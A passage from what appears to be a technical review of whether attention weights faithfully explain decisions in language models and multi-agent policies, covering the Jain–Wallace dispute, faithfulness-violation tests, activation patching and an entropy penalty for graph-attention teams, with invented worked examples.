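| Token | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length | Contribution to right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near object | 0.665 | 1.00 | 0.67 | +0.67 |
| Teammate | 0.245 | 3.16 | 0.77 | −0.98 |
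| Far object | 0.090 | 1.00 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

The contributions add up to −0.40, so the agent goes left. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector moves the teammate from second place to first. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, lists this among the proposed corrections to raw weights. The corrected weights are still never negative, so they don't show that the near object counts in favour of going right and the teammate counts against it.

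A value vector can also be close to zero. Suppose a teammate has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and the only other token is an object with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1. The teammate contributes nothing to the sum, but if it leaves, the object's weight rises from 0.1 to 1 and the output rises tenfold. The teammate's high weight does go with a large effect here, but only because it reduces the object's weight. Two tokens with the same weight can therefore affect the output for different reasons.

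With several attention layers, the weights in the last heatmap apply to cells that already mix information from different entities. For example, after the first layer, the near object's cell might hold 40% object and 60% teammate, and the teammate's cell 10% object and 90% teammate. If the second layer gives these cells weights of 0.8 and 0.2, tracing the content back gives $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.34$ for the object and 0.66 for the teammate, even though the heatmap seems to show an agent concentrating on the object.

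Different weights can also produce the same output. If three tokens have values of 1, 0 and 0.5, the weights (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) both give 0.5, although one heatmap highlights the first two tokens and the other highlights the third. With more tokens, the weights can vary in more ways without changing the output. Fifty weights that sum to 1 can vary in 49 independent ways. If a head's value vectors have 16 entries, keeping its output fixed rules out at most 16 of these, which leaves at least 33.

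### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, proposed that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different output. Jain and Wallace mainly tested text classifiers and question-answering systems in which a recurrent network processes the text in both directions before the attention layer, so each word's vector already carries information about the surrounding words.

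On sentences from film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged about 0.4, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For one negative review, the network highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that highlighted "was" and left the output at 0.01, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the difference between the two sets of weights was close to the maximum possible. A task on hospital records was an exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, a few telling words probably determined the output, and moving attention away from them did change it.

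Jain and Wallace computed these gradients with the attention weights held fixed, so the gradients leave out any effect a word has by drawing weight away from other words, as the teammate with a value of zero does. They also removed words one at a time and let the network recompute its weights. The effects measured this way agreed with attention no better (about 0.34 on the same sentences), so holding the weights fixed doesn't explain the weak correlation.

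In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the classifier's decision flipped. In their main models, 84% to 90% of decisions flipped neither when they removed the highest weight nor when they removed a random one. When only one of the two removals flipped the decision, it was usually the removal of the highest weight. They then removed weights from largest to smallest until the decision flipped, and compared this with an order based on gradients. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

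Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the weights can't be separated from the rest of the network, because the network computes them with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had chosen substitute weights separately for each text, and nobody had shown that a single trained network would produce those substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and thought it unreasonable to demand a unique one.

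Fixing all attention weights to be equal tests whether a task needs attention. This lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. The news classifier gained little from attention, so if shuffling its attention weights leaves its output unchanged, that is not evidence about attention in general.

Next they trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different weights, using the loss

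$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

TVD measures how far the new network's predictions $\hat y_a$ are from the original ones $\hat y_b$, KL measures how far apart the two networks' attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. On all four remaining tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found networks with clearly different weights and about the same accuracy as the original. This supports Jain and Wallace, although the weights could not move as far as they did in the search that treated each text separately.

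However, the imitators' weights were less useful in a different network. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that sees each word without its context and combines the words using weights taken from another network. On long film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the imitator's. Learned weights evidently carry information about which words are useful for the task, but the original network may still have reached its decision in some other way. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish explanations that are plausible to a reader from those that are faithful to the computation, and they advise caution to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention.

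Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same kind of adversarial training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and could not produce different weights. Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied tasks in which only one segment of the input determines the answer, so the right place for the weight is known. They found that ordinary training can produce accurate networks whose attention fails to identify that segment.

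### A test for the wrong sign

None of these experiments asked whether the highlighted word supported the decision or opposed it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, made this the whole test. They take the token $x^*$ with the largest explanation score $w(x^*)$, ignoring its sign, remove it, and measure how much the network's confidence in its original prediction $\hat y$ falls:

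$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

A violation occurs when $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Attention weights are always positive, so they produce a violation whenever removing the top token makes the network more confident. In one example, a network asked what a girl was eating answered "donut", and its confidence rose by 0.12 after the researchers removed the most heavily weighted parts of the image.

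The yielding agent from the table also fails this test. Softmax over its scores gives a 0.60 probability of going left. Removing the near object, which has the largest weight, raises this to 0.96, so the brightest token in the heatmap is the main influence against going left.

Such failures are common in the networks that Liu and colleagues tested. The table shows the share of violations on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news articles (AgNews) and questions about images (VQA 2.0). It covers raw attention and three versions that multiply attention by the gradient of the output with respect to the attention weight, or by part of that gradient.

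| Explanation score | Yelp | AgNews | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The two middle rows show the effects of correcting two faults of raw attention separately. For a single set of weights, multiplying by the gradient's sign leaves the same token ranked highest, so any improvement comes from correctly labelling that token as support or opposition. Multiplying by the gradient's size, which is never negative, can help only by changing which token ranks highest. Each correction helps on all three datasets, and the full product removes most of the violations.

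Liu and colleagues also found more violations as they added layers. Like occlusion, the test depends on how one removes a token, so they averaged over three removal methods to reduce this dependence. The test also covers only the top token, so an explanation could pass while ranking the others badly.

### Which objections apply to a small policy

Policies that play grid games differ from these language networks in ways that help attention's case. Jain and Wallace also tried a simple encoder that processes each word on its own, and the correlation with gradients on film-review sentences rose from about 0.4 to 0.69. In Serrano and Smith's models without any mixing before attention, the weights predicted decision flips about as well as gradients did, or better. A policy with one attention layer over separately encoded grid cells resembles these simple models. Its heatmap refers to actual cells,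 and the objection about mixtures mostly disappears. It returns as soon as the tokens exchange information beforehand, as the allies' tokens do in Hong's full network. (DA6-X can have any number of layers, according to its equations.)

The objection that different weights can give the same output depends on the number of tokens. With 50 tokens, an agent can have many sets of weights that give the same output. Each of Hong's agents has only two allies, so its weights on them are $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$. Changing $\alpha$ leaves a head's output unchanged only if both allies have the same value vector, so different heatmaps with the same output should be rare in a team this small.

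Even in a small policy, attention weights have no sign to show whether an input counts for or against a move, and the value vectors can still differ in length. These limitations matter more in coordination than in sentiment analysis, because a rival beside an object is a reason for one move and against another. Influence is at least easy to measure in a policy with four moves, because it is clear when the chosen move changes. Serrano and Smith considered such decision flips a suitable measure for tasks with few possible outputs.

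Wiegreffe and Pinter's check with equal weights can also be applied directly to multi-agent reinforcement learning. Iqbal and Sha did something similar for a critic, and on one task equal weights performed almost as well as learned ones. The DA6-X comparison has no version with equal weights, so we can't tell from its higher rewards whether the agents need the particular weights in the heatmaps or just the extra processing of their position.

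### How position can change a move but leave the weights alone

In DA6-X, the saliency vector brings the condition into the local encoder, and a residual connection would carry it past the attention step. Motokawa and Sugawara's equations treat each transformer layer as a single unit, so the analysis below assumes that DA6-X keeps the residual connection of Vaswani and colleagues' design. Motokawa and Sugawara do not make this argument.

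Let $s(c)$ be the saliency vector for condition $c$ as it enters the local encoder. For one layer and one head, leaving out the rescaling, its value after the attention step is

$$z(c) = s(c) + \alpha_0(c)\,v_0(c) + \sum_{j=1}^{I} \alpha_j(c)\,v_j$$

The sum runs over the cells of the view, and the heatmap of the scene displays its weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_I$. Position can change $z$ through these weights. It can also change $z$ in two ways that the heatmap doesn't show: through $s(c)$, which bypasses attention, and through the saliency vector's value and the weight it receives when it attends to itself.

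In the earlier worked example, a residual connection that added 0.6 to the score for going right in the lower-left quarter stopped the agent from yielding there, without changing any attention weight. Adding the scenes without the teammate shows what kind of conditional strategy this is:

| Quarter | Right minus left, without the teammate | Right minus left, with the teammate | Effect of the teammate |
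|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | 0.76 (goes right) | −0.40 (goes left) | −1.17 |
| Lower left | 1.36 (goes right) | 0.20 (goes right) | −1.17 |

As in the published scenes, the teammate reverses the agent's move in the upper-right quarter but not in the lower-left. Yet its effect on the scores is the same in both. The move does not change in the lower-left because the agent has a stronger tendency to go right in that quarter, whoever is around, not because it has learned that the teammate is harmless there. Someone predicting the agent's move in a new scene would need to know that the teammate's effect on the scores does not depend on the quarter, even though its effect on the move does.

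The residual connection can also let the response itself differ between quarters. After attention, a standard transformer layer passes $z$ through a small network of simple units. One unit might compute $\max(0, t + u - 1)$, where $t$ is 1 if attention has brought in information about a teammate, and $u$ is 1 if the saliency vector indicates the upper-right quarter. This unit is active only when both are true. If it lowers the score for going right, the agent responds to the teammate in the upper-right quarter and ignores it in the other, with the same attention weights in both.

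In the first layer of DA6-X, the attention weights on the cells cannot change alone. In matched scenes they can differ only through the query, which the layer computes from $s(c)$. A change of position that alters the weights must therefore also alter $s(c)$, and the residual connection carries that change to later layers. So the fall in the type C agent's weight from 0.128 to 0.106 comes with a second change, of unknown size, that the heatmap doesn't show. The later layers may have learned not to use this second change, but training does not favour information that passes through the attention weights just because a heatmap can display them.

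*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports an example of this problem in a language model that sometimes obeys and sometimes ignores an instruction not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most likely to use the word, average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used it and 0.012 when the model avoided it. Attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 either way. Averaging over heads and layers can hide a difference in a few heads, but a reader could not have used the average heatmap to tell whether the model had obeyed.

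### Swapping the weights between two quarters

An experiment could measure how much of a behavioural change passes through the attention weights. The researcher would run the same scene in the upper-right and lower-left quarters and record all the weights, then rerun it in each quarter with the weights overwritten by those from the other. Any difference in behaviour between the quarters that remains when the weights are the same must not have passed through the weights.

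Suppose an agent's tendency to yield follows the invented formula

$$\text{yield score} = 10 \times \text{weight on the teammate} + b(c)$$

where $b(c)$, the contribution of the residual connection, is 1 in the upper-right quarter and 0 in the lower-left. The agent yields when the score is above 1.5. With the published weights of 0.128 and 0.106, the four runs give:

| | Weights from upper right | Weights from lower left |
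|---|---|---|
| Everything else from upper right | 2.28 (yields) | 2.06 (yields) |
| Everything else from lower left | 1.28 (does not yield) | 1.06 (does not yield) |

The score differs by 1.22 between the two unaltered runs. Attention accounts for 0.22 of this, or 18%, and the other 1.00 remains when the weights are fixed. Swapping the weights never changes the move. If the factor in the formula were 100 instead of 10, the same small difference in weight would account for 2.2 of a 3.2 difference in score, or 69%. The heatmaps would be identical with either factor, so we need the experiment to tell the two cases apart.

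Both swaps are necessary because the routes may duplicate each other. For example, an agent might yield if the weight on the teammate is above 0.12 or if $b(c)$ is 1. In the upper-right quarter both conditions hold, so the agent still yields when the lower weight is swapped in, and attention appears irrelevant. In the lower-left quarter neither holds, so swapping in the higher weight is enough to make the agent yield. Kadem and Zheng describe a similar problem with attention heads. When two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both has a large effect.

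A few details affect what the result means:

- The researcher should replace the saliency vector's whole row of weights, including its weight on itself, so that the row still sums to 1. In a network with several layers, every row matters, since the cells pass information to one another.
- The outcome to compare is the margin between the two moves.
- As a control, the weights should also come from another place in the same quarter. If that swap disturbs the margin just as much, the effect has little to do with who can score where.
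- The test should cover many scenes and all six of the separately trained type B agents.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights applies only partly here. Jain and Wallace shuffled weights at random or searched for extreme ones, while these substitutes are weights that the same network produces for the same view. The mismatch between the weights and the saliency vector still did not occur in training, but it should do little harm when the two sets of weights are as close as the published ones.

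Among the team studies described so far, the closest to this test are Iqbal and Sha's, which gave the critic equal attention weights, and Gupta and colleagues', which removed the links between agents. Both show whether a team benefits from attention at all, but neither moves weights from one condition to another, so they can't show how much of a change in behaviour is due to the weights.

### Patching one component at a time

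Swapping attention weights is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher copies an internal value from one run of a network into another and records how the output changes. In language models, researchers often copy the output of one attention head and measure the change in the gap between the scores of two candidate answers. For an agent, the gap between the scores of two moves works equally well. Poupart and colleagues recommend applying activation patching, among other methods, to trained teams.

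In DA6-X, the saliency vector depends only on the conditional information when it enters the local encoder. Copying the whole vector from one quarter to the other at that point would have the same effect as moving the agent, so it would add nothing to the matched scenes. A useful patch has to be more selective. The weight swap, for instance, essentially gives the new vector to the attention computation and leaves the old one on the residual connection.

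Most patching studies change one component, or "site", at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examine what such experiments can miss. Their argument is easy to see with two sites in the yielding agent. Let $u$ be 1 if the saliency vector comes from the upper-right quarter, and $t$ be 1 if the view contains the teammate. Here are two possible rules for its tendency to yield:

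| $u$ | $t$ | Rule 1: $ut$ | Rule 2: $u + t - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The teammate matters only in the upper-right quarter under the rule $ut$, but adds the same amount everywhere under $u + t - 1$, where position just shifts the total. A researcher who starts from the scene where the agent yields and changes either the position or the teammate sees only the first three rows, which are the same for both rules. Seeing the fourth row requires changing both at once.

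Kadu and colleagues calculate how much changing one site at a time misses in general. They consider all formulas that combine the sites' values in terms up to the third degree. With two sites there are ten such terms, and if one site feeds the other through a linear relation, changing one site at a time determines only seven combinations of them, so it misses 30.0%. With five sites it misses 71.4%. Through an idealised softmax connection, however, it misses none of these formulas. In DA6-X, position and the teammate's cell enter the local encoder side by side, and neither affects the other before the attention step. That is a linear relation with a slope of zero, so changing one at a time cannot detect the product $ut$, which would make the response to the teammate conditional.

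Trained networks don't follow these formulas exactly. In 185 runs on three language models, patching one site at a time always detected at least some of an interaction of this kind. But in 171 of the runs, the measured signal of the interaction that the connection predicts was over ten times larger, in mean square, when both sites changed together. Kadu and colleagues also tested one well-known pair of heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Altering the earlier head changed the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. An interaction that patching could miss may therefore be tiny, so researchers have to measure its size.

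Motokawa and Sugawara's four scenes with and without the type C agent already include the combination that single-site patching leaves out. They report the agent's moves and its attention weights, but the network also computes a value for every move on each pass. Writing $m(u, t)$ for the value of going right minus that of going left, the interaction is

$$m(1,1) - m(1,0) - m(0,1) + m(0,0)$$

For the invented agent whose position acts only through an added 0.6, this is 0, although its moves match those of the type B agent. It is −0.66 when position acts through the query, as in the earlier worked example. Four numbers the trained agent has already computed would show whether its response to the rival differs between the quarters. The weight swap could then show how much of that difference passes through attention.

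## Removing the links that attention marks as important

If a high attention weight on a teammate means that the teammate's information matters, removing the link to that teammate should change what the agent does, and removing the links to everyone else should not. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) ran this test on teams whose agents exchange messages, in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*. They also found a training method that makes attention do much better on the test.

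### Blind agents that depend on messages

Their policies are graph neural networks, in which each node is an agent and each link carries a message. At every step, each agent $j$ encodes its own observation as a vector $h_j$, and a single graph attention layer combines the vectors for agent $i$:

$$h_i' = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\phi h_j$$

Here $\phi$ is a learned matrix and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. The sum includes agent $i$ itself. A small network then turns $h_i'$ into an action. Every agent always receives messages from every other agent.

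Attention weights are easier to interpret here because the network has a single layer, so each message contains only what its sender observed. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Interpretations* (2024) found that averaging attention weights over layers is not enough to explain a graph attention network with several layers.

The researchers used three simulated tasks and removed the agents' ability to sense one another:

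- In Blind Navigation, each agent travels to its own goal and tries not to collide with the others. It observes only its own position, velocity and goal.
- In Blind Passage, the team starts in formation on one side of a wall, goes through a narrow corridor and regroups on the other side.
- In Blind Discovery, the team searches for a landmark, and at least two agents have to be there at once. Each agent observes its own position and velocity, plus one bit that indicates whether the landmark is within its sensing range.

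Kailas and colleagues tested teams of three, four and five agents on each of three tasks, running 50 episodes from random starting states in each of the nine settings.

### Three explainers

An explainer assigns every link a mask value between 0 and 1, with higher values for links that supposedly matter more. Attention Explainer uses the attention weights as its mask values. GNNExplainer searches for a mask that preserves as much information as possible about the network's original output. A penalty pushes its values towards 0 or 1, but they can still fall in between. GraphMask looks for the smallest set of links that keeps the output within a fixed tolerance of the original, so it either keeps a link or drops it.

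GNNExplainer and GraphMask both search for links that reproduce the output, which is close to what the test measures. Attention Explainer does not search, so it is at a disadvantage in this test.

### Keeping the marked links, then deleting them

Let $F(G)$ be the network's output with all links intact. Applying the mask gives the explanation $G_S$. Subtracting every mask value from 1 gives its complement, $G \setminus G_S$, which contains what the explanation leaves out. The measures are

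$$\mathrm{Fid}_+ = |F(G) - F(G \setminus G_S)|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_- = |F(G) - F(G_S)|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}_\Delta = \mathrm{Fid}_+ - \mathrm{Fid}_-$$

Positive fidelity, $\mathrm{Fid}_+$, is high if the output changes a lot without the marked links, which makes them necessary. Negative fidelity, $\mathrm{Fid}_-$, is low if the marked links are sufficient to reproduce the output. A good explanation therefore has a large difference, $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$. (The labels are not used consistently in the literature. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes $\mathrm{Fid}_+$ as a measure of how well the important part preserves the prediction.)

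Unfaithfulness compares the same two outputs as negative fidelity, but as probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{GEF} = 1 - \exp\big(-\mathrm{KL}(F(G) \parallel F(G_S))\big)$$

It is 0 if the explanation reproduces the distribution exactly, and it approaches 1 as the two distributions move apart.

In an invented example, agent 1 of a three-agent team is at the mouth of the corridor and can go or wait. Its attention weights are 0.2 for itself, 0.7 for agent 2 and 0.1 for agent 3. The three messages have values of 2, −4 and 1, and their weighted sum is the score for going minus the score for waiting. This sum is $0.4 - 2.8 + 0.1 = -2.3$, so the agent waits with probability 0.909. Deleting a link removes its term from the sum and leaves the other weights unchanged.

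| Explanation | P(wait), explanation only | P(wait), complement only | Fid₊ | Fid₋ | FidΔ | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link from agent 2 | 0.943 | 0.378 | 0.531 | 0.034 | 0.498 | 0.009 |
| Link from agent 3 | 0.475 | 0.917 | 0.008 | 0.434 | −0.426 | 0.350 |
| All attention weights | 0.866 | 0.606 | 0.303 | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.009 |

The measures easily distinguish the right link from the wrong one. But they can't show whether agent 2 made the agent wait or go, because they take absolute values.

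The last row depends on how a mask with intermediate values works. In PyTorch Geometric, the software library that Kailas and colleagues used, the attention layer first multiplies each message by its attention weight, according to *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gatv2_conv*. The code in *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing* then multiplies the result by the message's mask value. If the mask is the attention weight itself, the explanation keeps $\alpha^2$ of each message and the complement keeps $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Agent 2's message then has a strength of 0.49 in the explanation and 0.21 in the complement, instead of 0.7 and 0.

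The attention weights rank agent 2 first, as the first explanation does, but their $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$ is only about half as high. The score therefore depends on the form of the mask as well as on which links it picks out. *GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues) combines the necessary and sufficient measures into a common framework and evaluates all-or-nothing masks and graded masks as separate settings. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) compares explainers at matched levels of sparsity, which prevents a method from scoring higher just because it keeps more of the graph.

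### Attention comes second, then first

With ordinary training, GNNExplainer had the highest $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$, followed by attention and then GraphMask. GraphMask also tended to be worst on unfaithfulness, where attention was marginally better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine settings and marginally worse in the other four. Kailas and colleagues attribute GraphMask's poor scores to its all-or-nothing masks, which can't represent partial influence. That is plausible, although an all-or-nothing mask scores best in the invented example.

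They then trained new teams with a penalty on attention entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\alpha), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\alpha) = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$$

The first term is the usual loss of their training algorithm, a form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The factor $\lambda$ was 10 for Navigation and 50 for the other two tasks. Entropy is highest when all weights are equal and 0 when one agent has all the weight. The idea is that an agent forced to be selective will keep the messages it needs most. (This differs from training for joint attention, which encourages agents to attend to the same things.)

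With the penalty, attention improved on both positive and negative fidelity, overtook GNNExplainer across all tasks and team sizes, and became the most faithful of the three methods. GNNExplainer's results were mixed. GraphMask became better at keeping sufficient links but worse at keeping necessary ones, so its $\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta$ hardly changed.

Kailas and colleagues checked their comparisons with Mann–Whitney U-tests, which compare the ranks of two sets of values, and applied the Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when there are many comparisons. These tests cover variation between episodes, but not between training runs of the same team from different seeds, and the study doesn't report how many runs there were. Variation between runs matters because the preferred teammate of Hong's agents changed from one run to another.

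Pandey and Vashisht had already added such a penalty to text and image networks, and *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) uses one to make attention look more plausible to readers. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) found no evidence that concentrated attention makes language models easier to interpret, and suggested that concentration may lead them to mix more context into each token before attention. Kailas and colleagues' agents cannot do this, because each encodes its own observation separately.

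### What the proof establishes

Kailas and colleagues support the penalty with a proof that lower entropy separates the explanation from its complement. For Attention Explainer, the mask value of each link is $\alpha_{ij}$ and its value in the complement is $1 - \alpha_{ij}$. The distance between the two, added up over all links, is

$$D(\alpha) = \sum_{i,j} |\alpha_{ij} - (1 - \alpha_{ij})| = \sum_{i,j} |2\alpha_{ij} - 1|$$

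This function is convex. By Jensen's inequality, which bounds the average of a convex function from below, the distance $D$ can't be less than $N^2 - 2N$ for a team of $N \geq 2$ agents. It reaches this minimum when attention is spread evenly, and equals $N^2$ when every agent puts all its weight on one agent. Negative entropy is also convex and is also lowest when attention is even. Kailas and colleagues conclude that minimising entropy widens the separation.

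The endpoints are correct, but two convex functions with the same minimum don't have to rise together. Consider one agent's row of weights. If no weight exceeds one half, every term $|2\alpha_j - 1|$ equals $1 - 2\alpha_j$, and because the weights sum to 1, the row's total is $N - 2$ however they are divided. If the largest weight $m$ does exceed one half, the total is

$$N - 2 + 4\left(m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

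So the separation starts to grow only when one agent takes more than half of the attention. For a team of three:

| Attention weights | Entropy | Distance for the row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 | 1.0 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.040 | 1.0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.693 | 1.0 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.950 | 1.4 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.394 | 2.6 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Ignoring one agent and splitting the weight between the other two lowers the entropy by more than a third, but the distance stays at its minimum. The next row has higher entropy and a larger distance, which is the opposite of what the proof is supposed to show. In a team of five, going from even weights to a 50:50 split between two agents cuts the entropy by 57% and leaves the distance at 3.

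Kailas and colleagues noticed that $D$ is flat near even attention, and gave this as a reason for penalising entropy instead of rewarding distance directly. But the flat region is large. A row of weights picked at random from all possible rows lies in this region with probability $1 - N/2^{N-1}$, which is 25% for three agents, 50% for four and 69% for five.

The proof also concerns only the masks. $D$ doesn't depend on what the messages contain, so the separation can be large even if the favoured message has no effect on the action. Kailas and colleagues hypothesize that separation leads to better fidelity, and they support this with experiments.

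The distance is the same whichever agent receives most of the attention, even if it is the agent itself. In Kailas and colleagues' formulation of the layer, an agent's knowledge of its own goal in Blind Navigation affects its action only through its message to itself. A strong penalty on spreading attention might therefore lead the agent to concentrate on that message and neglect its teammates. Deleting the message would then change the action drastically and give a high $\mathrm{Fid}_+$, but this wouldn't be evidence of coordination. Reporting fidelity separately for links between different agents would show whether the high score depends on those links.

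### Penalising a correct map for being flat

Why did attention's scores improve so consistently? One reason may lie in how graded masks work. Suppose that all messages are identical and the output is simply their weighted sum, which is 1. With the library's masking, the explanation then retains $\sum_j \alpha_j^2$ of the output and the complement retains the rest, so

$$\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta = 2\sum_j \alpha_j^2 - 1$$

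Three equal weights give a score of $-0.33$, and five give $-0.6$. Yet the attention map is perfectly accurate in both cases, because every link contributes the same amount. If one agent has all the weight, the map is just as accurate, but the score is 1.

The score can therefore rise after training with the penalty because the policy has become easier to summarise, even if the map is no more accurate. This may also be why GNNExplainer gained less. If the penalty simply made the important links easier to find, GNNExplainer, which searches for them, should benefit too. Kailas and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to GNNExplainer's hard optimisation problem and to its simplifying assumptions, which suit the graph datasets it was designed for better than teams of agents.

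A random mask would help distinguish these possibilities. Amara and colleagues include one among the methods they compare, as does the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), but Kailas and colleagues compare only the three explainers with one another. For attention, the best random mask would shuffle the actual weights among the links. Shuffling changes nothing if the weights are even, and a poor score then reflects that evenness. If attention is concentrated, the real map should score far better than the shuffled ones.

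### The cost to the team

The next table compares teams trained with and without the penalty. In Navigation and Passage, success is the proportion of agents that reach their goals. In Discovery, it is the proportion of episodes in which the team finds the landmark.

| Task and team size | Reward | Success | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 | 2.32 → 2.29 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 48 → 49 |
| Navigation, 4 | 3.05 → 3.03 | 0.96 → 0.94 | 61 → 64 |
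| Navigation, 5 | 4.75 → 4.64 | 0.80 → 0.90 | 201 → 176 |
| Passage, 3 | 54.5 → 55.6 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 45 → 49 |
| Passage, 4 | 44.5 → 32.1 | 0.69 → 1.0 | 120 → 120 |
| Passage, 5 | 37.9 → 33.2 | 0.91 → 0.99 | 85 → 100 |
| Discovery, 3 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.87 | 112 → 145 |
| Discovery, 4 | 0.99 → 0.96 | 0.99 → 0.95 | 95 → 135 |
| Discovery, 5 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 113 → 109 |

Kailas and colleagues describe the loss as "little to no" degradation. This is fair for Navigation, but it understates the loss in the other two tasks. In Discovery, teams of three took 29% more steps and teams of four took 42% more, although step counts varied greatly between episodes.

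The most striking case is Passage with four agents, where reward fell by 28% while the proportion of agents that got through rose from 69% to 100%. With 50 episodes for each team, the fall in reward is about 2.7 times its standard error, so differences between episodes are unlikely to explain it, but a difference between training runs might. The proportion of episodes without a collision between agents also fell, from 58% to 32%, so the second team evidently solves the task differently. With three agents, that proportion rose instead, from 30% to 69%, and reward barely changed.

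Because of these differences, someone who wants to understand an existing team can't retrain it with the penalty and treat the new attention map as an explanation of the old behaviour. The retrained team may coordinate differently. The results favour GNNExplainer for explaining the original teams. The penalty looks like a reasonable choice for training a new team if the designers want readable attention and can check its effect on performance.

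One could try to get both by training a copy to imitate the original team's actions while penalising the entropy of its attention, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter trained imitators with different attention. The copy's map would be relevant to the original only as far as their actions agree, which is easy to measure.

### Early training and larger teams

Kailas and colleagues also tested three-agent Navigation teams partway through training. After 20% of training, the team with the penalty had a success rate of 0.75, against 0.22 for the team without it. By the halfway point they were about equal, at 0.95 and 0.97. The explainers ranked in the same order as at the end of training. In this experiment the penalty also improved GNNExplainer's fidelity, though less than it improved attention's.

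A graph policy can run on a larger team without further training, so Kailas and colleagues tested policies trained with three, four or five agents on teams with up to three more. Attention's advantage over GNNExplainer shrank as the difference in size grew, until neither was reliably better. They suggest that the penalty has less effect at team sizes the agents never trained with.

Arithmetic alone could produce the same result. Suppose an agent in a team of three gives its favourite a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, a ratio of 3 to 1. If three more agents join and their messages get the same attention scores as the less favoured ones, the favourite's weight falls to $3/8 = 0.375$. This is below one half, so the distance $D$ for that row returns to its minimum, although the agent's preferences have not changed.

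### Teams never train with missing messages

Like occlusion, deleting links can give a network inputs unlike any in its training data. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, argue that this makes the usual fidelity measures unreliable. In one of their examples, the network was trained on complete molecules, but the explanation for why a molecule is mutagenic is a chemical group with only two links.

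The teams in Kailas and colleagues' study have a similar problem, because every agent received every message throughout training. With the library's masking, the remaining weights don't add up to 1 either. If attention is even in a team of three, the messages kept in the explanation arrive at a third of their usual total strength. The agent may react more to this unusually weak input than to the loss of any particular teammate. When attention is concentrated, the total stays close to 1 and the input is more like what the agent received in training, which gives teams trained with the penalty another advantage in the test of sufficiency.

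*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by testing many randomly edited graphs that contain the explanation, instead of the explanation alone. For a team, one could replace a teammate's message with one the teammate sent at another time, so that the agent still receives a normal set of messages. Designers could also drop links at random during training, which the attention layer Kailas and colleagues used has an option for. Like the entropy penalty, though, dropping links would change the policy.

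### Fidelity for each condition

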